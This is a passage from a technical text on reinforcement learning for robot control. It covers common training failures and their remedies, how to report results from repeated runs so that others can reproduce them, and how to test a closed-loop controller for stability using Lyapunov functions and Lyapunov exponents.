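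If state 2 leads back to itself, each update there shrinks w, multiplying it by 0.996, so it takes 24 of them to undo one update at state 1. A program that updates each state as often as the plant visits it makes more than enough updates at state 2, because the plant spends nearly all its time there. If the program instead samples the two states equally often, w diverges for any γ above 5/6.

Three ingredients together allow this:

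- function approximation, which makes states share weights, so that changing one prediction changes others
- bootstrapping
- off-policy learning, in which the states in the data come up at different rates from those under the policy that the critic evaluates

Sutton and Barto named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that any two of these are safe together for critics like this one. Soft actor-critic uses all three, while PPO learns from fresh data and so almost avoids off-policy training.

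The usual remedies weaken one ingredient without removing it. A target network computes the targets from an older copy of the critic. If the program refreshes the copy every 100 updates, w only doubles between refreshes, but it still diverges. Another remedy adds up n recorded rewards before using the critic, which replaces γ with γⁿ in the update. In this example, the divergence stops at n = 69. The drawback is that long returns from old data include actions that the current policy would not take.

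van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, examined how often this happens with neural networks. They trained variants of Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Many runs passed that limit, and some predictions rose above a million, but none grew until the numbers overflowed. Most came back down below 100.

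Plain Q-learning produced impossible values in 61 per cent of runs. The rate was 94 per cent with one-step returns and 21 per cent with ten-step returns. Double Q-learning, in which one network chooses the action and a more slowly updated copy scores it, produced impossible values in only about 10 per cent of runs. Sampling surprising transitions more often made the problem worse for both methods. Performance tended to be poor in runs with impossible values, though it was good in a few with values around 1,000, probably because the critic still ranked the actions correctly.

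The same test works on any plant, because no correct prediction can exceed the largest possible reward per step divided by 1 − γ. For the humanoid reward described earlier, which is at most 15 points a step, this limit is 1,500. In soft actor-critic, the limit must also allow for the entropy bonus.

### Overestimated values

A critic's predictions can be within the possible range and still be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. A policy that picks the action with the higher estimate will pick one with an estimate of +1 three times out of four, so the chosen estimate averages 0.5. If this happens at every step, bootstrapping accumulates the errors, and with γ = 0.99 the overestimate settles at 49.5.

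Taking the smaller of two independent critics' estimates lowers the average from 0.5 to −0.125. With ten actions to choose from, the average falls only from 0.998 to 0.887. This fits Xue and colleagues' warning that paired critics are often not enough for robots with many joints, where the policy can find actions far from any recorded data.

Their own critic predicts a bell curve of possible returns instead of a single number, and makes smaller corrections where the curve is wide. They compared it with a critic that sorts returns into fixed bins, keeping the policy design the same. The bell-curve critic did better on all nine tasks, with about twice the return on a hard balancing task.

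One can detect overestimation by running the policy from recorded states and comparing the discounted returns with the critic's predictions. Paired critics are a reasonable first remedy, but they can make the predictions too low. For FastSAC, averaging the two critics' predictions worked better than taking the smaller one.

Critic errors also compound more easily when the network's weights and internal signals grow. Kim and colleagues started from a plain critic and added FlashSAC's stabilising parts one at a time, recording the sizes of the weights, signals and gradients. With the parts in place, none of these grew uncontrollably, and performance improved. Weight normalisation, which rescales the weights to a fixed length after every update, gave only modest gains by itself, but Kim and colleagues kept it because it made training more robust when samples were scarce.

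### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. This can happen with units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every state, its gradient is also zero and it stops learning. Wu and colleagues list other causes, including fitting the earliest data too closely and gradients that weaken over time.

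The typical symptom of lost plasticity is a return that rises and then flattens or falls while good new data keep arriving. Other faults produce the same symptom, so it helps to count the inactive units or to train a fresh network on the stored data. If the fresh network does clearly better, the old one has probably lost plasticity.

Remedies include making fewer updates per sample, normalising internal signals and resetting part of the network. Wu and colleagues used sample weight decay, which draws a stored transition with a probability proportional to

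max(0.1, 1 − age/T)

In the single-simulation experiments, T was 80,000 steps and the buffer held a million transitions. With these settings, the newest 7 per cent of transitions in a full buffer make up about 30 per cent of each batch.

A related fault can stop learning from the start. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained simulated robots from camera images, with 40 runs per task. On a walking task, several runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those did not improve in the next 500. Runs that shared a starting network and first experience ended with almost unrelated scores, so bad luck at the start was not the cause. Starting with a pretrained image network did not help.

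The fault was in the policy's last step, which uses the tanh function to squeeze each action into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero, 0.01 at an input of 3 and 0.0002 at 5. In the failed runs, the inputs to tanh were so large that the actions stayed near their limits and the policy's gradient almost vanished. Scaling the last layer's inputs to a fixed length was the most effective single fix. Combined with other changes, it reduced the standard deviation between runs more than threefold, averaged over 21 tasks.

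### Too much exploration noise

Noise can also push actions to their limits. Soft actor-critic usually adds its noise before the tanh that bounds the action. When the standard deviation is at the common cap of 7.4 and the mean is zero, 79 per cent of actions exceed 96 per cent of the limit in one direction or the other, so the robot's joints swing between extremes. Seo and colleagues chose a cap of 1 for FastSAC, which lowers that share to 5 per cent when the standard deviation is at the cap.

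The logs then show noise at its cap and most actions near their limits, and the policy does much better with the noise switched off. The exact amount matters less once the noise is moderate. Kim and colleagues tried five target standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.25 and got similar final scores.

### Gradients through long rollouts

Unlike PPO and soft actor-critic, some methods differentiate the plant's dynamics, using a learned model or a differentiable simulator. They calculate how each action affects every later state and use those derivatives to update the controller, which can make the updates less noisy.

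The calculation multiplies one factor per step, so for the example plant the product over t steps is (1.2 − K)ᵗ. With the unstable gain K = 0.1, this is about 13,800 after 100 steps. With K = 0.794 it is practically zero, so a cost that depends only on the final state gives almost no information about early actions.

In a chaotic plant, the gradient explodes even though the state stays bounded. The rule x(t+1) = 4x(t)·(1 − x(t)) keeps x between 0 and 1, but the derivative of the current state with respect to the initial state doubles in size at each step on average. After about 128 steps, it exceeds the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) explains that the gradient contains the same products of derivatives that describe how nearby trajectories separate. Their average growth rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which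 is positive in a chaotic system.

The loss function affects how soon gradient growth becomes a problem. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) compares two losses for training models that feed their predictions back in as inputs. One led to infinite or undefined gradients on every chaotic system tested. The other, which has a bounded slope, reduced the gradient growth.

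The main remedy is to differentiate through only a few steps and let a critic estimate the rest, as TD-MPC2 does when it scores a plan. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) uses one such method, short-horizon actor-critic. A short rollout keeps the gradient manageable but relies more on the critic. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) cites earlier work in which only a narrow range of rollout lengths trained well. Contacts remain difficult even over short rollouts, because a foot landing slightly earlier can change the gradient sharply.

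Scaling down or clipping large gradients prevents overflow but does not correct their direction, which in a chaotic rollout depends on tiny details of one trajectory. Plotting the gradient's size on a logarithmic scale against the rollout length shows the problem early, since exponential growth appears as a straight line.

### When stabilisers hold training back

Most of these remedies date from when a single simulation supplied the data. Wu and colleagues tested whether such remedies still help when a thousand simulations run at once, and used the results to develop WarpSAC. They started from FlashSAC and varied how it samples stored data, its weight normalisation and its number of critics.

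| Version | Sampling | Weight normalisation | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashSAC | Uniform | On | 2, taking the smaller |
| WarpSAC-L, for limited data | Favours recent | On | 2, taking the smaller |
| Intermediate version | Favours recent | Off | 2, taking the smaller |
| WarpSAC-A, for abundant data | Favours recent | Off | 1 |

The tests covered 67 tasks with five runs each. One simulation produced a million steps in the limited-data setting, and 1,024 simulations produced 50 million in the abundant-data setting.

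With limited data, weight normalisation gave the best final return on three of the four highlighted tasks, and switching it off was slightly better on the fourth. With abundant data, switching it off matched or improved results on three of the four groups of tasks. The single critic did best on the fourth group, the robot-arm tasks, but was less consistent for a humanoid on rough ground. This is probably because both stabilisers limit errors on actions missing from the data. When the data already cover those actions, the limits mainly stop the critic from fitting the values accurately.

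Averaged over training, WarpSAC scored 23.1 per cent higher than FlashSAC on 14 abundant-data tasks, compared with the 4.5 per cent gain on limited-data tasks mentioned earlier. These gains, and the large gain on the box-carrying task, include the effect of the change in sampling, so they do not isolate the effect of removing the stabilisers. A reported 19.1 per cent gain per unit of training time on one group of humanoid tasks is weaker evidence, because the team estimated FlashSAC's training times there from its own runs.

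The effect of sampling is easier to isolate. With the smallest network and limited data, sampling recent transitions more often raised the final return from 210 to 467 on a humanoid running task and from 627 to 924 on a walking task. On two harder tasks, the gains were 21 and 17 per cent. The advantage shrank on the easier tasks with larger networks.

With abundant data, switching off weight normalisation markedly helped the smallest networks on two humanoid tasks, but it helped larger networks less.

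The two settings also differed in their tasks, batch sizes and number of updates per sample, so the experiments do not prove that the amount of data alone reverses the effect. But Kim's modest gains from weight normalisation and Seo's preference for averaging critics both came from training with many simulations, which also suggests that the amount of data matters. A team with thousands of simulations should therefore test its controller without these two stabilisers before assuming it needs them.

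### FastSAC's early lead

Some stabilisers are still needed even when data are abundant. *FastDSAC* (Lu, Dun and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms on four simulated humanoid walking tasks. FastSAC improved very quickly at first but then became less stable, and on two of the tasks its performance peaked early and declined. FastTD3 improved more slowly but steadily. Lu's FastDSAC, a different method from the one of the same name by Xue and colleagues, had the highest final return on all four tasks.

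Lu and colleagues blame rare, extreme actions in the critic's targets. Their remedy leaves exploration alone but replaces the next action in each target with

a′ = μ + c·tanh(u − μ)

where μ is the policy's average action and u is the random action it would otherwise use. With their default c = 0.001, the target action is almost exactly the average. In a comparison on two tasks, this did better than the unrestricted random action, especially on rough ground, and using the average itself generally did worst. The team attributes that last result to a lack of variety in the actions, but a change of at most 0.001 adds very little variety. The formula also changes the entropy term, which may explain more of the difference.

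Lu and colleagues suspect that FastSAC loses plasticity, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they measured returns and not the networks. They also ran each method only three times per task. The result need not contradict Seo's, because a 15-minute training run may stop before any decline begins. In either case, it makes sense to save the policy regularly and keep the version that does best in separate tests, rather than the last one.

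### From symptom to remedy

Almost any of these faults can make the return fall, so a team also needs to log predicted values, action sizes, noise levels and gradient sizes. Comparing a failed run with a successful one that used the same settings often shows which of these quantities changed first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ | Divergence through bootstrapping | A slower target network, or more rewards before using the critic |
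| Predictions are possible but well above actual returns | Overestimation | The smaller of two critics |
| Predictions are well below actual returns | Too much pessimism | The average of two critics, or a single critic |
| Weights and internal signals keep growing | Compounding critic errors | Normalising the internal signals |
| The return never rises, actions stay at their limits and the policy's gradient is near zero | Saturated outputs | Normalising the signals before the last layer |
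| The return rises and then falls, and a fresh network learns better from the same data | Lost plasticity | Fewer updates per sample, and more recent data |
| The return rises and then falls, and the critic's targets are very noisy | Extreme actions in the targets | Limiting the target actions |
| Noise stays at its cap, and the policy does much better without it | Too much exploration | A standard deviation of at most 1 and a low starting temperature |
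| The gradient grows exponentially with rollout length | An unstable or chaotic rollout | A shorter rollout that ends with a critic |
| A small network learns slowly despite abundant data | Weight normalisation that is too restrictive | Switching it off |

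## Measuring results that others can reproduce

A change that fixes one training run may not help another run of the same code. A training program uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights, choose starting states, add exploration noise and pick stored transitions for each update. The random seed determines the sequence of these numbers. With a different seed, a robot may discover a good movement slightly earlier or later. Because the policy collects its own training data, that small difference affects what it learns afterwards.

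In Bradtke's one-variable example, the starting guess determined which of two rules training found. A program that drew this guess at random would produce working controllers with some seeds and useless ones with others.

A neural network's starting weights cause only part of the variation between training runs, since Bjorck and colleagues found that runs with the same starting weights soon diverged. They also found that testing each policy on a limited number of episodes added little variation compared with the differences between the policies themselves.

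### Seeds, settings and codebases

In 2017 it was not unusual for a paper to average fewer than five runs, or to report only the best few of a larger number. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, showed how misleading this could be. They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. If the curves had been labelled as two different methods, readers would probably have concluded that one was better.

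There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the groups will look different by chance. The experiment therefore shows that averaging five runs can give a misleading result, but not how often it does. On a second robot, which hops on one leg, the difference was not significant. Islam and colleagues also noted that several public codebases included tools for finding the best random seed. They recommended averaging more than five runs and reporting how many were averaged.

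*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reported the same split, then tested settings and codebases with five runs per result. Three public versions of TRPO with the same settings scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The standard errors were between 140 and 317, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the best and the worst. Enlarging PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 lowered the score from 2,201 to −1,180, though the team did not retune the other settings for the larger network.

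The choice of task also affected which method looked best. DDPG, an off-policy method, scored 5,037 on HalfCheetah against TRPO's 1,255, but 1,632 on the hopping robot against TRPO's 2,965. On a walking task, five runs were too few to show which of two methods was better. One scored 44 per cent higher than the other, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 81 per cent lower to 112 per cent higher.

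### Details in the code

Published descriptions of an algorithm leave many choices to the programmer. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine such choices in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. They include rescaling the rewards, normalising the measurements, lowering the learning rate during training and setting the initial weights in a particular way. The TRPO code used for comparison lacked these details, so earlier tests of PPO against TRPO had changed both the algorithm and the details.

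Engstrom and colleagues separated the two effects by training PPO and TRPO with and without the extra details. They also trained PPO without its clip. They searched for good settings for each version and trained at least 80 policies for each average.

| Version | Extra details | Walking robot | Hopping robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
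| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the clip | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The details raised PPO's scores by 17 to 20 per cent and TRPO's by 9 to 76 per cent. With them, PPO beat TRPO by 8 per cent on the walking robot, roughly tied with it on the hopping robot and lost clearly on the humanoid. The team tuned the details for TRPO but used the library's defaults for PPO, which may partly explain TRPO's lead on the humanoid.

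PPO without the clip scored between 13 per cent less and 3 per cent more than standard PPO, whereas training without any limit on the updates failed badly in Schulman's original test. The results may differ because Engstrom and colleagues retuned the version without the clip. On the walking robot, this gave a learning rate less than a fifth of PPO's, and smaller steps can partly replace the clip. An experiment that removes one component without retuning the other settings may therefore exaggerate how much that component matters.

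### Supposedly identical implementations

Many researchers assume that one software library's version of PPO is as good as another's. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers that made this assumption about PPO or other algorithms. Hundal and colleagues tested the assumption with differential testing, a software engineering technique that gives several programs the same input and looks for differences in their output. Because training is random, they compared the scores of repeated runs instead of single outputs.

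They trained five libraries' versions of PPO on 56 Atari games with the same settings. With five runs per game, this came to 1,400 runs. They scored each run as

(R − R_random) / (R_human − R_random)

where R is the average reward over the last 100 episodes, and the other two values are the rewards of random play and of a professional human tester. A score above 1 is better than the human.

Three versions of the algorithm, from the libraries Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines, beat the human in half of their runs. The versions from RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15 per cent. Tianshou's developers traced their result to a misleading code example in their own repository. The algorithm's code may not have been at fault, but a researcher who followed the example would still have had a poor baseline.

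The three better versions looked equally good on average but differed significantly in nine of the 56 games. Chance alone would produce about three such games at the usual 5 per cent level, but some of the differences were far too large to be due to chance. In Atlantis, Baselines scored 2.09 million and the other two scored 0.88 and 0.95 million, because Baselines allowed episodes to run past 108,000 frames and the other two did not. With the same limit, Baselines scored 0.85 million, and the significant differences disappeared in three of the nine games. After Hundal and colleagues reported the remaining differences, developers found two more inconsistencies that might explain them.

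Using a different implementation of the same algorithm can also change a study's conclusions. In three experiments on the best settings for DDPG, Islam and colleagues found that the largest network did best, that leaving the rewards unscaled beat scaling them, and that batches of 128 beat smaller ones. Hundal and colleagues repeated these experiments with another library's version of DDPG, and only the batch size result held up. The largest network only matched a smaller one, and scaling the rewards made no clear difference. With five runs per setting, however, the repeat could have missed a modest advantage for the largest network or for unscaled rewards.

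The master's thesis *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025) extended the comparison to PPO, SAC and TD3 on simulated robots. Results from three libraries matched the originally published ones in 38.9 per cent of cases, were worse in 31.5 per cent and better in 29.6 per cent. Some of the mismatches may come from the small number of runs, again five, or from changes to the simulator since the original papers. The algorithms mostly ranked the same across libraries when the libraries used the same settings, but not when each used its own defaults.

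Janssens also found that when several simulations run in parallel, Stable Baselines3 counts one step for each simulation, while CleanRL's SAC and TD3 count one step for the whole set. This distorts comparisons of sample efficiency. With eight simulations, a setting of one million steps gives CleanRL's versions eight million samples.

### A hundred runs on each task

Five runs cannot show the full range of outcomes. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on every one of 59 simulated control tasks, for 11,800 runs in total. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million, with one simulation at a time. They scored each run by its average return over all of training, so a run that learns late scores low even if its final policy is good.

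Only about 32 per cent of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal curve. With 100 runs, the test detects even mild departures from normality, so this figure alone does not show how large the departures were. But some distributions were heavily skewed, and others had two peaks. On the pendulum-swingup task, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, with scores near zero.

A small study could easily miss a failure rate that high. If each run fails independently with probability 0.3, the chance that every run succeeds is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, for five runs and 0.7¹⁰, or 3 per cent, for ten. The last column of the table shows how high the true failure rate could be, at 95 per cent confidence, if none of the runs failed.

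| Runs | Chance of seeing no failure if 30% fail | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 14% |

Rarer failures take more runs to detect. If 10 per cent of runs fail, it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Tanaka and Mahmood measure the spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles (the scores that 5 and 95 per cent of runs fall below), divided by the range of possible scores. They used this measure to compare PPO and SAC with TD-MPC2, the planning method described earlier, and its predecessor TD-MPC. The table shows the spread averaged over tasks, as a percentage of the possible range.

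| Method | Steps per run | 5th percentile | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 20.6 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 1 million | 22.2 | 26.4 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 18.2 |

TD-MPC varied least, and both planning methods scored higher than PPO and SAC with far fewer samples. The percentiles and medians cover 48 tasks, but the spread covers only 21. The team excluded any task on which at least one method's 95th-percentile run scored below 20 per cent, because runs that all fail look consistent. TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run fell below that threshold on 17 of the 48 tasks. By comparison, the spread was at most 5 per cent in the team's supervised learning experiments, such as image classification, where the training data stay fixed.

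These results may not hold for the fast methods described earlier, which train on thousands of simulations at once. A change that makes one method more consistent also may not help another. Normalising the networks' internal signals narrowed the spread of PPO's results, but generally left SAC's unchanged or widened it.

### Why a confidence interval does not show the spread

A confidence interval on the mean shows how precisely the experiment has estimated the mean, but not how widely individual runs vary. Suppose that 30 per cent of runs score 0 and the rest score 800. The true mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. After 100 runs, the 95 per cent interval for the mean is about 560 ± 72, or 488 to 632, yet no run scores in that range. With 10,000 runs, the interval shrinks to about 560 ± 7, but each new run still has a 30 per cent chance of scoring 0.

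The standard deviation does not shrink in this way, but it can still hide the failures. In this example, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 193 to 927, which leaves out every failed run. The 5th and 95th percentiles, 0 and 800, describe the range of outcomes much better.

Small samples also make results unreliable. Two groups of five runs from this same distribution differ by at least two failures about 30 per cent of the time, which puts their averages at least 320 points apart. If all five runs in a group succeed, the standard deviation and the width of a bootstrap interval are both zero. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the recorded runs, with repeats allowed, and measures how much their averages vary, so it cannot account for failures that did not occur in those runs.

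A plot of the average learning curve has the same weakness. For these runs, it would level off at 560, although no individual run did. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing every run faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

### A procedure for comparing methods

Henderson and colleagues advise that before using a method as a baseline, a team should check that its own implementation reaches the published score. Every method then needs the same tuning budget, such as 50 combinations of settings with three runs each. It helps to run the final comparison on seeds that weren't used for tuning, since the winning settings may have scored well partly because of lucky seeds.

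**Number of runs.** The team should choose this number before seeing the results. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and the smallest difference worth detecting is d, a standard approximation for the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 16·(σ/d)²

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation at the 5 per cent level, a comparison needs 16 runs per method. A difference of half a standard deviation needs 64. A few pilot runs give a rough estimate of the standard deviation, although they can miss rare failures. Janssens cites earlier work by Colas and colleagues that recommends at least 20 runs for comparisons using the bootstrap.

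Every policy should be tested with the same starting states, disturbances and time limits, and with exploration noise switched off. Testing each policy more often helps less than training more policies. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory on a benchmark of small grid worlds. Detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points between them took 43 training seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three.

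The number of test conditions also limits how general a claim can be. In the same work, estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 seeds for a claim about the 64 test maps alone, but 178 for a claim that also covered new maps. Adding test maps would take less computation than adding seeds to support the wider claim, since it requires no further training. Adding seeds or maps does not correct a biased test, such as Bora's synchronised pushes.

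**Summary statistics.** The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Agarwal and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to reduce the influence of outliers when comparing algorithms. They had found that judging a change by five-run averages alone could make a useless change look helpful about half the time. This is expected, because two equally good methods are equally likely to have the higher average.

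The interquartile mean is suitable for comparing methods, but it can hide unreliability. In the example above, where 30 per cent of runs score 0, the interquartile mean of 100 runs is 720. If only 25 per cent failed, it would be 800, the same as if none had failed. It is therefore best reported with a bootstrap interval, the 5th percentile, the median and the number of failed runs.

The probability of improvement is also useful. It is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another. Researchers estimate it by comparing every run of the first method with every run of the second, counting each tie as half a win. Hundal and colleagues called one implementation better only if the whole confidence interval was above 50 per cent and its upper end exceeded 75 per cent. The second condition excludes differences that are real but too small to matter.

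**Publication.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends reporting safety violations, computing cost, failure cases and robustness as well as reward. To let others repeat the work, a team also needs to publish:

- the code, with the versions of the library and simulator
- all settings, the ranges searched and the tuning budget for each method
- the reward, discount factor, time step, termination rule and time limit
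- the number of parallel simulations and how the program counts steps
- the score of every run, including crashed and discarded ones
- the rule for choosing which saved policy to test

### When enough runs cost too much

Twenty runs per method can be impractical if one run takes a month, as it did for the largest TD-MPC2 model. But for many control tasks, doing that many runs is now more practical than it was in 2017. With Seo's 15-minute recipe, 20 runs take five hours on one graphics card. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved a set of safety tasks onto graphics cards, which made training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. This let them compare seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, normally with ten seeds each.

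They chose ten seeds because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. This is a reasonable way to set the number of runs for comparing averages, but it is less suitable for finding rare failures, because an interval can look stable before any failure has appeared.

Researchers with a limited budget must choose between testing on more tasks and doing more runs on each. Hundal and colleagues favour more tasks, and point out that small recommended subsets of the Atari games would have left out six of the nine games in which the good versions of PPO differed. Their reasoning applies to people who want to know which algorithm is better in general, but an engineer with one plant has only one task and learns more from repeated runs on it.

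Pairing seeds can reduce the number of runs needed to compare two methods. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes running both methods with the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. If both methods have variance σ² and their paired scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Pairing therefore halves the number of runs needed when ρ is 0.5 and doesn't reduce it when ρ is zero. A pilot experiment can measure ρ. Bjorck's runs were almost uncorrelated even with the same algorithm and the same start, so pairing would have helped little.

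If a team can do only three runs, it can still publish all three curves and limit its claims accordingly. Three successes show that the method can work, but its failure rate could still be more than half.

### Shipping one policy

A company that needs a controller for its robot can train ten policies and install the best one. Even if 30 per cent of runs fail, the chance that all ten fail is about 6 in a million. An unreliable training method can therefore still produce a reliable controller, as long as the company can recognise a good policy.

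Choosing the policy with the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose ten policies all have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and the company tests each one 20 times. The best score will be about 93 per cent on average, although the policy that earned it is no better than the others. The company therefore has to test the chosen policy again under new conditions, and only the second result is a fair estimate. *Memory or a Clock?* does this by choosing a saved policy on one set of maps and testing it on 64 new ones.

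On a real robot, the number of trials limits how much a test can show. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot arms trained by imitation and found that the same saved policy scored differently when tested again. Four policies that differed only in their training seed succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 trials. The second policy's nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent, so ten trials give little information about how often it fails.

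The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a sequential test for comparing robot policies. The test checks results as they come in and stops once they are clear enough. It needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials for the same statistical reliability. The survey also warns that trials may not be independent if they share an operator or a setup. Ten trials in one afternoon with the same object and lighting provide less evidence than ten spread over different days. Changing the control rate or the length of the measurement history also changes the system under test, so earlier results may no longer apply.

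A team should publish how many policies it trained and how it chose among them. If the published result is the best of ten runs, another group that repeats the training once will typically get a worse result and may wrongly conclude that the original was false.

Choosing the best of several runs works less well for a controller that learns on the real plant, because every failed run happens on hardware. There, the 5th-percentile score and the number of failed runs matter more than the best score.

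## Testing the closed loop for stability

The policy with the best return out of ten training runs can still fail to stabilize its plant. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, point out that the return can't be used to judge stability. A poor return doesn't prove instability either. On the example plant, the gain K = 2 is stable, but its cost is seven times the optimum.

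A controller can earn a high return and still be unstable. A short trial may end before a slow divergence becomes visible, as with the gain K = 0.1. Rare failures may barely lower the mean return. If a robot earns 1 point a step in runs of 1,000 steps, but falls after 100 steps in 2 per cent of them, its mean return is still 982. The test may also start only from easy states, and a variable that the reward leaves out can diverge without lowering the return.

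As shown earlier, the example plant's undiscounted cost over an endless run is finite only if the loop is stable. Training uses short runs, discounting or rewards with a lower limit, so a finite cost in training doesn't guarantee a stable loop.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, like the height of a point in a bowl. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step the closed loop takes from a state other than the target. For a continuous V on an ordinary plant, these properties prove asymptotic stability without computing any trajectories.

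On the example plant, V = x² works. Under u = −0.794x the next state is 0.406x, so V falls by 83.5 per cent a step, from x² to 0.165x². For a general gain K, V falls whenever 1.2 − K lies between −1 and 1, which gives the same stable range as before, K between 0.2 and 2.2.

The optimal cost 1.952x² is also a Lyapunov function for this loop, because the remaining cost drops at each step by that step's cost. A critic is therefore a natural candidate for V, though the drop is no longer guaranteed when future costs are discounted.

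If a candidate fails, the loop may still be stable. Suppose the measurement arrives one step late, so that x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 0.794·x(t−1). This loop is stable, but from x(t) = 1 and x(t−1) = 0 the next state is 1.2, and x² rises to 1.44. The state now includes the previous measurement, so V has to include it too. The function

V = x(t)² − 1.2·x(t)·x(t−1) + 0.794·x(t−1)²

is positive except when both values are zero, and substituting the plant's equation shows that each step multiplies it by exactly 0.794. For a nonlinear plant there is no general recipe for finding such a function.

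### The region of attraction

Now limit the action of the original plant, without delay, to 0.5 in size. The rule u = −0.794x reaches this limit when x is about 0.63. Beyond that point the next state is 1.2x − 0.5, and V = x² falls only if

1.2x − 0.5 < x, which means x < 2.5

The same holds for negative states. The region of attraction, the set of states from which the loop returns to its target, is therefore every state between −2.5 and 2.5. As noted earlier, no controller with this actuator can have a larger one.

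Near the edge, it takes many steps to tell a run that will succeed from one that will fail, because the gap between the state and 2.5 grows by a factor of only 1.2 a step. After ten steps, a run that starts at 2.4 has only reached 1.88, and one that starts at 2.6 has reached 3.12. A test whose starting states all lie between −1 and 1 would never reveal the edge.

A steady disturbance shrinks the region. A constant push of +0.1 moves the edge on the positive side from 2.5 to 2.0, and with a push of +0.5 the actuator can no longer bring a positive state back. It therefore makes sense to include realistic disturbances when measuring the region.

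### Chaos under high-scoring policies

For a walking robot with dozens of state variables, finding a Lyapunov function is rarely practical. It is much easier to measure what happens to a tiny disturbance. The largest Lyapunov exponent is its average growth rate,

λ = (1/t)·ln( separation after t steps / starting separation )

for a very small starting separation and a large t. For the example plant it is ln 0.406 = −0.90 with K = 0.794, and ln 1.1 = +0.095 with K = 0.1. A plant with n state variables has n exponents, one for each independent direction. If the largest is positive but their sum is negative, nearby trajectories separate while the set of states they occupy shrinks in volume. This is chaos. The state typically stays within bounds, but nobody can predict it far ahead.

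Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponents for soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer on seven simulated tasks, with three training runs each. They switched off all randomness and introduced one disturbance of size 0.0001 for each state variable. Every ten steps they recorded how much the disturbances had grown, then reset them to their original size and to independent directions, because otherwise they would all line up with the fastest-growing direction. They averaged the growth over 1,000 steps and 20 starting states.

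All three algorithms earned high rewards on the walking and running tasks, and all three had positive largest Lyapunov exponents there. In one example, changing a walking robot's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge visibly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably.

Young and Pugeault attribute this to the reward, which leaves some dimensions unconstrained. The reward for the simulated humanoid's walk, for example, depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. If two arm movements earn the same reward, training doesn't push the controller to make one converge to the other. Consistent with this explanation, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on tasks that reward holding the plant at a fixed position. But Dreamer had positive exponents on the same tasks, so the reward can't be the only cause.

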